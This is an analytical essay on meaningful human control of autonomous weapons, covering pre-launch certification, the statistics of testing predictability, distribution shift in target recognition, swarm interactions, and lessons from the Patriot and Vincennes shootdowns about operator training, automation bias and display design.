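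The memorandum gives little indication of what the update should say about design. According to the White House, the annual reviews are meant to account for the rapid development of AI and to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. Neither aim establishes whether a munition needs an abort mechanism.

### Certification instead of last-second control

Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, mainly argues that people who have to decide in the last seconds before a strike often decide badly. It proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification" of weapons.

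The essay begins with two accidents. In 1994 American F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Planners working from faulty maps had provided the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a supply warehouse about 500 yards away.

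The essay argues that requiring people to monitor a weapon until impact puts them in much the same position as the F-15 pilots, who faced a moving target with poor information and little time. It accepts that such monitoring is technically possible with some weapons, which transmit camera pictures until they hit. The pilot can shift the aim point or steer the weapon away if the target turns out to be wrong, but has a few seconds to take in the picture, perhaps while under fire. On this view, the officials who approve a fixed target days or weeks ahead have the most meaningful control.

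Certification would have two layers. First, a senior decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate and state under what conditions. Second, the weapon's makers and buyers would have to prove that it can identify and engage such a target better than a person could in similar circumstances, including when something unexpected happens. They would have to meet international standards, and manufacturers would lose their US legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

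The embassy bombing is an awkward example for this proposal. The planners had time, maps and a review process, and they still approved the wrong building. The mistake happened in the first layer, where the essay would put most of the control. A check in the last few seconds might not have caught it either, since a pilot who sees a building at the expected coordinates has no particular reason to call off the strike.

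Other evidence also shows that people are poor at recognising targets. CNAS cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people had made most of those misidentifications. But these were mostly mistakes about whom to attack, which a supervisor who can only abort cannot make. If that supervisor is slow or confused, the weapon usually does what it would have done anyway, or a legitimate target survives. Human error under pressure is therefore a good reason not to rely on an abort, but a weak reason to leave it out. The stronger reasons for leaving it out are its cost, the vulnerability of the link, and the danger that commanders will be less careful before launch because they expect someone to catch mistakes later.

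The proposed standard also compares a weapon acting alone with an unaided person. A munition might beat an unaided pilot and still do worse than the same munition with a supervisor, and the second comparison is the one that matters for this dispute. A good average also would not rule out a shared fault that sends twenty munitions after the wrong target at once.

The essay acknowledges that certification was far off in 2019. Engineers did not know how to test such systems for errors, and image-recognition software could fail on something as simple as a school bus lying on its side. The essay concluded that no weapon relying on machine learning to find moving targets would meet the standard in the near future. If governments had adopted the standard, it would have amounted to something close to a moratorium on such weapons, with an exception for missiles like the Tomahawk that fly to mapped,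 stationary targets. Some armies have not waited for certification. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Just Security, can use AI to select and engage targets without an operator.

### Judgement in design, planning and command

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, opens an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point with an imagined strike. An armed drone finds enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It requests permission to attack, but its operators are still deliberating when the time is nearly up, so the drone fires, killing six civilians. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operators had meaningful control, because developers had set the limits of the drone's behaviour and a planner had brought it into the area and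 authorised it to strike in remote places.

The drone in Trabucco's story takes silence from its operators as permission to fire, and somebody must have decided that it should. If its designers had made it wait for an answer, the six people would have lived, though the drone would have lost other targets whenever its operators were slow. This supports her claim that some of the most important decisions come long before the attack. She also argues that requiring an operator to approve each strike would defeat the purpose of autonomy, which is to avoid the slowness and mistakes of human decisions. For some weapons, this assumes that the extra speed is worth having, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

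Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* develops the same idea. Engineers exercise judgement when they select training data and design the interface. Commanders do so when they decide whether to deploy the weapon and limit it to an area, a period and certain categories of target. The essay holds that these limits can be more effective than a last-minute intervention, because operators get tired, trust the machine too much, or can't keep up with it. It recommends that states stop offering vague assurances of human control and specify who makes each judgement, and when.

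This is the most plausible version of the pre-launch view, partly because it concedes the most. The Just Security essay accepts that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how the surroundings will change, and that testing cannot predict every outcome. It therefore keeps a role for operators, who "guide, observe, and terminate", and calls them the final safeguard. Trabucco does not claim that the decisions at all these stages add up to meaningful control. Both essays object to treating the operator's last-second decision as the whole of human control, but neither shows that an army can do without that decision when a weapon chooses among targets that nobody has looked at.

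Judgement embedded in this way also depends on people having time to exercise it, and armed forces at war are short of time before launch as well as after. On 28 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum to speed up approvals of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Faster approval is easier to defend for a gun that shoots down drones over a base than it would be for a munition that searches a town for vehicles.

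## Whether a weapon's behaviour can be predicted

The officials who approve a weapon before it enters service and the commander who launches it both rely on a prediction of what it will do. If control ends at launch, nobody can correct the weapon when that prediction is wrong. An operator who can intervene until impact may be able to, but she still has to predict roughly when the weapon is likely to go wrong, because one person can't watch twenty munitions equally closely for two hours.

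*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities. A system is understandable if people can follow the reasons for what it does, and a weapon can be predictable without being understandable. For example, a munition might strike the right kind of truck in every test even though its designers do not know which features of the image it relies on.

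*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which someone can say what a system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. A munition that always mistakes one model of bus for a troop carrier is predictable in this sense, and a commander who knows about the mistake can keep the munition away from the bus routes. A munition that makes the same mistake one time in fifty, for no reason anyone can find, is harder to use safely.

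### Output, behaviour and effects

People who call a weapon predictable may mean that they can foresee its output, its behaviour in a real battlespace, or its effects on people and objects.

The output is the software's classification of a sensor reading, such as "tank, 94 per cent". If the software is fixed and has no random element, the same picture will produce the same output every time, so engineers can predict the output for any picture they already have. Predicting it for a new picture is harder because some AI models are sensitive to small changes in their input, so a slightly different angle or shadow may change the output.

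A weapon's behaviour depends on the conditions where it is used as well as on its software. What a loitering munition does can depend on the wind, where the enemy has parked, and which vehicle it happens to detect first. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) notes that even if the software never made a mistake, the operators might not know when or where the munition would strike. Armies buy these munitions partly because they don't know exactly where the targets are, so they accept some of this uncertainty deliberately.

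A weapon's effects depend on both the target and what is near it. If the enemy puts a radar on the roof of a clinic, a radar-hunting munition raises the same problem as UNIDIR's example of the heat-seeking missile and the bus. The munition's output is correct and it behaves as its designers intended, but its seeker measures radio emissions and cannot detect patients. The easiest tests to run measure output, although the rules of distinction and proportionality mostly concern effects.

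Holland Michel asks what level of predictability is appropriate in any given use of a weapon. *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's press release about the study, conceded that it was unclear how to measure or enforce such a threshold. The study recommended developing standard metrics for grading predictability, according to *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*. A year later, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) wrote in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's findings, that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, because it varies with the surroundings and with how well the people involved understand the system. A manufacturer who advertises a weapon as "99 per cent predictable" therefore tells the buyer very little unless they also describe the surroundings and users the figure applies to.

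### What a clean test record proves

A munition that attacks the wrong thing once in every 200 flights, on average, has about a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 test flights without doing so. Testers therefore cannot conclude from 300 flights without this error that a munition never makes it.

To work out what 300 clean trials do prove, let p be the true chance of failure in one trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly ask how large p could be before such a clean run would have less than a 5 per cent chance of happening:

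(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical paper, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley and urges surgeons to learn it, because they may assume an operation is safe when none of their patients has yet been harmed.

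If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. With one failure in 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would need roughly 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

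Whether 1 per cent is acceptable depends on what counts as a trial. If p is the chance of a mistake in a whole flight, one flight in a hundred goes wrong. But p might be the chance of a mistake about each civilian vehicle that the munition examines. If it examines 1,000 of them while searching a town, a rate of 1 in 10,000 gives it nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one mistake per flight, assuming that the mistakes are independent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a rate of about 1 in 100,000 per vehicle, which testers could show with some 300,000 trials without a mistake. They could hardly launch that many munitions. They can run the software on that many recorded pictures, but this would test only its output.

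The rule of three requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, explains. Weapon tests can easily violate both conditions. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used a set of European military footage with 3,316 frames. If a detector made no mistakes on any frame, dividing 3 by 3,316 would give an upper bound of 0.09 per cent on its failure rate. But the frames come from only 80 videos, and frames from the same video tend to show the same vehicles in the same light. Counting videos instead raises the bound to nearly 4 per cent. The crews also filmed at only two sites. If the detector's failures depend on the site, there were effectively two trials, and the exact formula then allows a failure rate of up to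 78 per cent.

Failures also aren't independent when munitions share software, because they share its faults. If the software confuses snow-covered tractors with tanks, a year of testing in all weathers might put the failure rate at 1 per cent, with nearly all the failures on three or four snowy days. Testing more copies of the munition on a clear day wouldn't reveal the problem, because the copies are all alike and the tests need to vary the weather.

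Even perfectly run trials only support claims about conditions like those tested. Three hundred flights without a failure over a desert are very weak evidence of how a weapon will behave over a town. Testers can't try every combination of conditions because the number of combinations grows too quickly. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reviews software that recognises targets in radar images and lists what such software should withstand. The list includes changes in the target's pose, moving parts, changes of shape, two kinds of image distortion, objects that hide part of the target, deliberately misleading inputs and jamming. Three settings of each of these eight factors would give 6,561 combinations, and testing each combination 300 times would require nearly two million trials.

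The US Department of Defense's (DoD's) *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on testing AI-enabled systems, states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are inherently unpredictable in practice and some models are complex and opaque. DoD's later *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that "black box" components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. It advises testers to break the mission and the system into parts, test repeatedly, combine the evidence and keep checking throughout. This seems like the best available approach, but some of the evidence about a weapon may arrive only after soldiers have started using it, which makes it harder to settle the question of control before launch.

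### When the surroundings change

Distribution shift occurs when the data a system processes in use differ systematically from the data it was trained on. Recent experiments give some idea of how much this can affect vehicle recognition.

One line of work uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes as the radar moves. For decades researchers mostly tested SAR recognition on MSTAR, a set of images from 1995 in which every vehicle stands on grass. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger set with five realistic scenes. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes tests on both.

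In one test on MSTAR, the experimenters blanked out the middle of each image, which contained the vehicle, and left only a frame of background 16 pixels wide. The network still named the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, about seven times the rate expected by chance. A small network trained from scratch showed the same effect. Evidently the backgrounds in MSTAR differ from one type of vehicle to another, and networks learn these differences because they help identify the vehicle.

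On the newer set, the network was right 96.8 per cent of the time in the scenes it had learned from and 22.8 per cent of the time in new ones. Given only the background, it scored 75.6 per cent in the old scenes and 6.9 per cent in the new. Given only the vehicle, it scored 30.8 per cent in new scenes, so the background had been causing some of its errors. But this gain recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost between old and new scenes, which suggests that much of the drop has other causes. The network's original 22.8 per cent is within the range of official results for comparable networks on the new scenes, which runs from 12.9 to 33.6 per cent.

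These are research networks, and weapons makers may have better data. The networks also had to name the exact type of vehicle, and a munition that confuses two types of army truck may still have attacked a lawful target. Still, the result is a serious warning about testing only in familiar scenes. A team that did so would have seen 96.8 per cent and had no reason to worry. Thousands more trials in those scenes would have made the estimate more precise, but no more relevant to a new location.

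Liezenga and colleagues, who work for research institutes and arms companies in several European countries, tested whether freely available software could find military vehicles in ordinary video without any military training data. They ran eight families of detectors trained on civilian pictures on footage from a French military site and a snowy test area in Norway, where trees or rain hid some of the objects. The footage was new and private, so none of the models could have seen it. The score was average precision, which combines how many of the real objects a model finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the model's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

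The best model scored 29.3 per cent. Small objects seen from the air were the hardest, and no model got above 10 per cent for them on a stricter version of the score. The experiment doesn't measure how much performance drops from familiar to unfamiliar conditions, because the researchers had no model trained on military footage for comparison. It also doesn't test distinction in the legal sense, since tanks and civilian vans both counted as "vehicle". Some models' scores fell because they drew a box around a tank but left out the barrel, which would hardly matter to a soldier. The researchers' conclusion, that developers still need training data from the setting where they intend to use the software, is well supported.

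In a 2021 UNIDIR press release, Holland Michel argued that autonomous systems are unique because their ways of failing are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The radar experiment suggests that "unforeseeable" is too strong for some of them. A tester who thinks of blanking out the vehicle can discover the reliance on background before anyone fields the weapon. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) lists "goal misgeneralization" as a danger, in which a system learns something that matches the designers' aim during training but not elsewhere. The network that learned to recognise patches of grass is a simple, similar case. Engineers can look for such shortcuts, but they can't know that they have found them all.

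### Enemies who choose the conditions

Unlike snow, enemies deliberately try to fool munitions, which undermines the testing calculation in a different way. A low failure rate is reassuring if failures occur at random. But if one arrangement in 10,000 makes the software mistake a bus for a tank, or a tank for a haystack, an enemy who finds that arrangement can produce it every day, even though it would seldom occur by chance.

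The enemy might want to hide its own vehicles, draw the munitions to decoys, or redirect them at civilians to discredit the side that launched them. Each aim calls for a different test. A decoy doesn't need to exploit a fault, because a cheap transmitter that sends out a real radar signal fits a radar-hunting munition's target profile. The American directive therefore sensibly requires developers to test weapons against an adaptive enemy. But the testers playing the enemy have limited time and can try only the tricks they think of, while the real enemy can keep trying for as long as the weapon is in service.

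### Learning after deployment

Software built by machine learning does not necessarily keep learning after deployment. Engineers can do most of the training of a munition's recognition software before deployment and then freeze it. A frozen system is easier to test because the software in the deployed weapon is the same as the software that passed the tests.

If the weapon does change its own software by learning in service, the failure rate in the rule of three is no longer constant, and earlier trials tested software that has since changed. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, makes this point among others. Even without such learning, normal testing could not cover every situation in which an autonomous system has to decide. Weapons that learn separately would also come to behave differently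 from one another, which would reduce the danger that all of them share one fault but make a test of one less informative about the others.

Extra training can make software better at one task and worse at another. Liezenga and colleagues gave their models extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities and suburbs. For one of the stronger models, the score on views from the air rose from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent, while its score on views from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent. The engineers did this training deliberately and measured the result. A weapon that adjusted itself to a month of fighting in open fields might become less able to cope with a town, without anyone knowing until it reached one.

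Loitering munitions destroy themselves when they strike, so a single one has little opportunity to learn. More realistically, an army would probably collect recordings from each day's flights and send out new software every week. The Pentagon's requirement to retest after software changes covers this, but running 30,000 new clean trials each week would be difficult. Bode and Watts would go further and prohibit all machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, because it may change how predictable particular targeting decisions are. That would also rule out frozen recognisers, which seems broader than the problem of learning in use requires, although the radar experiment shows that frozen recognisers have problems too.

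### Many weapons at once

Testing one munition may not show how twenty will behave together. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions between autonomous systems, such as those in a swarm, can create feedback loops and other unintended effects, and that this may be more likely when the systems use machine learning.

Suppose that munitions in a group share their target identifications, and that each raises its confidence in an identification when another reports the same one. One munition wrongly identifies a tractor as a tank with 60 per cent confidence. A second, which would have put the likelihood of a tank at 40 per cent by itself, receives the report and raises its estimate to 65. The first then treats this as independent confirmation and goes up to 80. The munitions have gathered no new information about the tractor, but their confidence is now high enough for them to attack.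 Each is following its rules correctly, and testing one munition alone could never reveal the problem.

Engineers who expect this particular loop can prevent it, for instance by labelling reports so that no munition counts its own observation twice. It is harder to rule out other loops. Twenty munitions form 190 pairs, and their behaviour may depend on the order in which they see things or on which of them the enemy shoots down first. They can also interact with allied or enemy weapons that the testers may not have access to. Spazian and colleagues note that extra safety mechanisms can make the system more complex and weaken oversight by its operators, so adding them is only a partial answer.

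It is unclear how serious this problem is today. The Turkish company STM has described tests of its Kargu-2 munition in swarms of up to 20, but Bode and Watts cite an assessment that many of the swarms that manufacturers advertised were either remote-controlled or preprogrammed. The interactions that worry UNIDIR occur only among weapons that respond to one another. Armed forces publish little about how groups of such weapons behave in trials, so the argument rests mostly on experience with other complex systems.

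### Unpredictable in detail, bounded in effect

Supporters of control before launch can reply that a commander doesn't need to know everything a weapon will do, only that its effects will stay within acceptable limits whatever it does. Nobody could have predicted when a CAPTOR mine would release its torpedo or at which submarine, but there were no civilian objects at that depth for it to hit. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly argues that full predictability is not always necessary or practical for AI in general, and that people sometimes use AI because they want results they couldn't have foreseen.

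The reasoning is sound within limits. If every object the weapon could strike is a lawful target, and striking any of them would cause no excessive harm, it makes no legal difference which one it strikes. The commander can then rely on a prediction about the area, which is easier to make than one about how the weapon will behave.

A limit on a weapon works best when it doesn't depend on the software whose mistakes it is supposed to contain. A gun bolted to a ship cannot travel into a city, however badly its recognition software fails. A limit such as "attacks only tanks" is much weaker, because it relies on the same software that might mistake a tractor for a tank. Limits on area and time are mostly of the stronger kind.

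The commander must also know what is inside the limits, and that knowledge must stay accurate while the weapon is active. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, suggests that older defensive weapons have raised fewer concerns partly because their users are present and can see when the surroundings change. But this helps only if someone watching can adjust the weapon or switch it off, so the good record of these weapons is only partly evidence that control before launch works.

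Limits on area and time largely fail to replace prediction in a town. Even if an army confines a munition to one square kilometre for ten minutes, hundreds of people and vehicles can be inside that area. The limits reduce the worst case, but one munition may still hit a full bus, and twenty may hit several. Whether the attack is acceptable then depends on how likely the software is to select the wrong target, which the commander still has to predict.

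Limits on harm also don't make a weapon useful. A munition that recognises only a quarter of its targets may be lawful over a battlefield without civilians, but soldiers relying on it to stop a column of tanks will be in danger.

Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, recommend that armies introduce AI-enabled weapons gradually and within clearly defined operational envelopes, meaning sets of conditions in which their use is allowed. If the envelope matches the test conditions, the testing calculation applies again, at least roughly, and the army can widen the envelope as it tests more. But it is hard to notice when the weapon has left the envelope. A munition can check its position against a map, but it has no similarly simple way to check whether the enemy has repainted its trucks or whether the background has changed in a way that affects the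 recogniser. In the radar experiment, nobody would have expected the ground around the vehicle to matter so much.

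## Whether operators understand the weapon well enough to control it

If a munition cannot detect that it has left the conditions its makers tested it in, a person may have to notice instead. A commander can keep it away from conditions it handles badly before launch, and an operator who can still communicate with it may be able to do so afterwards. Both need to know what those conditions are.

The operator of a munition that searches for tanks needs to know what it treats as a tank, which might include some tractors, and when it fails, perhaps in snow or at dusk. If she supervises it in flight, she also needs to know whether it is still searching or has begun its dive, and whether it will attack without her approval. And she needs to know what her commands will do. "Pause" might make the munition circle, or it might only stop it from choosing new targets while it finishes a dive it has started.

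An operator can know all this without being able to explain the software. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an American Patriot air defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) explains that a timing error made the Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Engineers knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long without restarting it. A crew that had been told how often to restart the computer could have avoided the problem without understanding the timing error.

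To control a weapon, operators need a working knowledge of how it behaves. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for over 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators often need a deep knowledge of the system, including how its algorithms lead it to act. This deeper knowledge is also about behaviour. A crew should know which flight paths the computer will label as a missile, and they can learn that without reading any code. If the software has learned from examples, perhaps nobody can state such rules, and the crew has to rely on whatever failures the testers happened to find. Engineers do need to understand the internals, because otherwise they may not be able to correct a fault that a crew has reported.

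### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, operators can also abort an interceptor in flight.

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the US deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using that mode.

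Crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Scuds in 1991, since ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. Hawley says the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the war that it kept relying on the automatic mode, while it cut the crews' training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the known problems of supervising automated systems. The laboratory published a version in 2005 as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation*, after Patriots had shot down two friendly aircraft.

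### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display identified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent it an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage.

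The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the Tornado's flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected what Iraq was known to have.

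The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted challenge but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the battery contacted its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had no access to the wider air picture.

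The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats but not the specific Iraqi ones, and it did not focus on recognising false alarms. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Ding notes that operational testing had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or covered it in the operators' training.

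It is not entirely clear how much the crew decided. The Ministry of Defence describes them as launching the missile, while the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, calls Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". The difference may not have changed the outcome for the Tornado much, since a crew with this training would probably have either approved the shot or let it happen.

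### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an extra check before each shot. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

Two days after the first shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at the battery, but no one was hurt. A reporter who was with a Patriot battery, quoted in an account in the AI Incident Database, compared the experience to a bad science fiction film in which the computer starts inventing targets.

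On 2 April, a Patriot system tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine into a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

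The Tornado's crew died because people misjudged what the computer would classify as a missile. White died because the tactical director either did not know what mode the batteries were in or forgot what the order would do in that mode. The order was part of a safeguard that people had added to limit the automation. A supervisor who can only abort attacks cannot start one through a misunderstanding, but most operators have more controls.

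An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to terminate the engagement after the interceptor was in the air. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias. He believed the crews had done what they were trained to do, and he doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that a military investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not say which procedures, so it is hard to tell whether the two accounts conflict.

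### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence. Patriot engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. The board concluded that a largely automatic system and operators trained to trust it would suit a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war.

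The share of alarms that are false depends on the mix of traffic as well as on the computer's accuracy. If the computer recognised every real missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, then over 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles it would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. If the enemy had fired 500 missiles instead, fewer than 1 per cent would be false. An operator who knows only that the computer is "99.99 per cent accurate" cannot tell which situation applies. In the actual war, Patriots fired in eleven engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft.

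The board also blamed the IFF system, which had performed badly in many training exercises, and the lack of shared information between air defence systems. It called for operators to have more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory reached similar conclusions but was more critical of the Army as an organisation. The Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to oversee it, and had not accepted that supervising an automated system is a different job from operating a manual one. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be.

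Ding puts more of the blame on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software, because they didn't get most user feedback until it was too late to change the design. He doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better, since they would have had so little time and information to overrule the computer. That seems right about experience alone, but the British inquiry's finding about waiting suggests that a different doctrine could have saved the Tornado even with the same crew and computer. The crew would have had to accept some risk, since waiting is dangerous if the missile is real.

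### What the shootdowns say about the two views

Patriot's operators could stop it from firing and could abort an interceptor in flight, but it still killed three airmen. The power to stop a weapon is of little use to an operator who believes it has identified its target correctly. This counts against requiring only that operators be able to intervene until impact, but it fits ICRAC's original list. ICRAC also asked for full awareness of the situation and enough time to think, and the crew that faced the Tornado had neither.

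The case is also difficult for those who would settle control before launch. Most of the causes did lie in earlier decisions. Tighter criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, loaded IFF codes or a different approach route for returning aircraft might each have prevented the first shootdown without anyone having to think quickly. But the people who made those decisions had years to get them right. They had test results, training exercises and a written warning from 1992, and they still sent the system to war with known faults. That left the crews as the last people who could have caught the mistakes.

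Patriot as the Army used it in 2003 would also have failed Horowitz and Scharre's standard, which includes training that gives operators effective control. Both views therefore require operators who understand the weapon. Under the pre-launch view, the commander must know enough to decide whether to switch the system on and in which mode, while the other view also requires the operator to be able to recognise a particular mistake as it happens.

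### Automation bias and long watches

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that people tend to ignore evidence against a computer's answer, or do not look for any, especially when time is short. She draws on older research on automation bias, including a 2004 paper by the engineer Missy Cummings. To explain the tendency, she uses Noel Sharkey's distinction between slow, deliberate reasoning and fast, automatic reasoning. Automatic reasoning fits fragments of information into a familiar story and overlooks what is missing. The faster the system works, the less likely deliberate reasoning is to correct the first impression.

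The Patriot crews behaved much as this research would predict, but we cannot tell from the accidents how strong the bias is. Inquiries examine crews' mistakes, not the occasions when an operator correctly overrules the computer. We also cannot tell what the same crews would have done without the computer's label. They might have fired anyway at a fast object descending towards them with no IFF reply. To separate automation bias from the difficulty of the task, an experimenter would have to give similar crews the same radar tracks with and without the computer's classification, include some tracks that the computer gets wrong, and compare the errors.

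Boredom makes the problem worse. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this and that expecting them to do it reliably is unrealistic. When something unusual happens, operators who have only been monitoring are slower to notice it and to work out what is going on.

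A more accurate machine can make its operator more complacent. If a system proposes 20 strikes a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, its operator will see an error about once every 50 days. By then she has seen about a thousand correct proposals, and Hawley says long runs of success make operators complacent. The more accurate machine may still be safer overall because it makes fewer errors. But its safety can't be estimated by combining its error rate with the share of errors that a fresh, suspicious operator catches in a short test, because after 50 days the operator is no longer fresh or suspicious.

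### Displays that show the mode and the doubt

On 3 July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. Ding found that Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, had argued during development for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads or on paper during a battle.

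Aegis may have misled the crew in another way. By one reconstruction, it automatically gave the airliner a new track number and matched the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. When the crew asked for an update using the old number, they would have received the Navy aircraft's altitude. An alert about the change could have prevented this.

Civil aviation offers a model. *Automation*, a design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, requires automated systems to alert users when the automation has failed or degraded or when they have selected a potentially unsafe mode, and to allow manual override. A Patriot display built on the same principle could have warned the tactical director that "ready" meant "fire at this track now".

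A display could also show how doubtful a classification is. The crew facing the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile. They might have waited if the display had also shown that a descending aircraft would fit the criteria, and that the battery had not tried one of the two IFF codes. But a confidence figure comes from the same software that made the classification, so it may be wrong in the same conditions where the software fails. Extra information also takes time to read, and later studies of the *Vincennes* cited information overload as well as awkward displays as causes. A list of missing facts would probably help more than a percentage, because a crew can act on it by trying the other code or calling headquarters.

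These cases are good evidence of what designers should avoid, but they do not show how many mistakes a better display would prevent. Designers would have to test that with operators while they can still change the design. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions relevant to safety came at the concept stage. His example of a better process is the US Air Force's flight-planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. The example covers only one operation, and a fault in planning software is less dangerous than one in a weapon.

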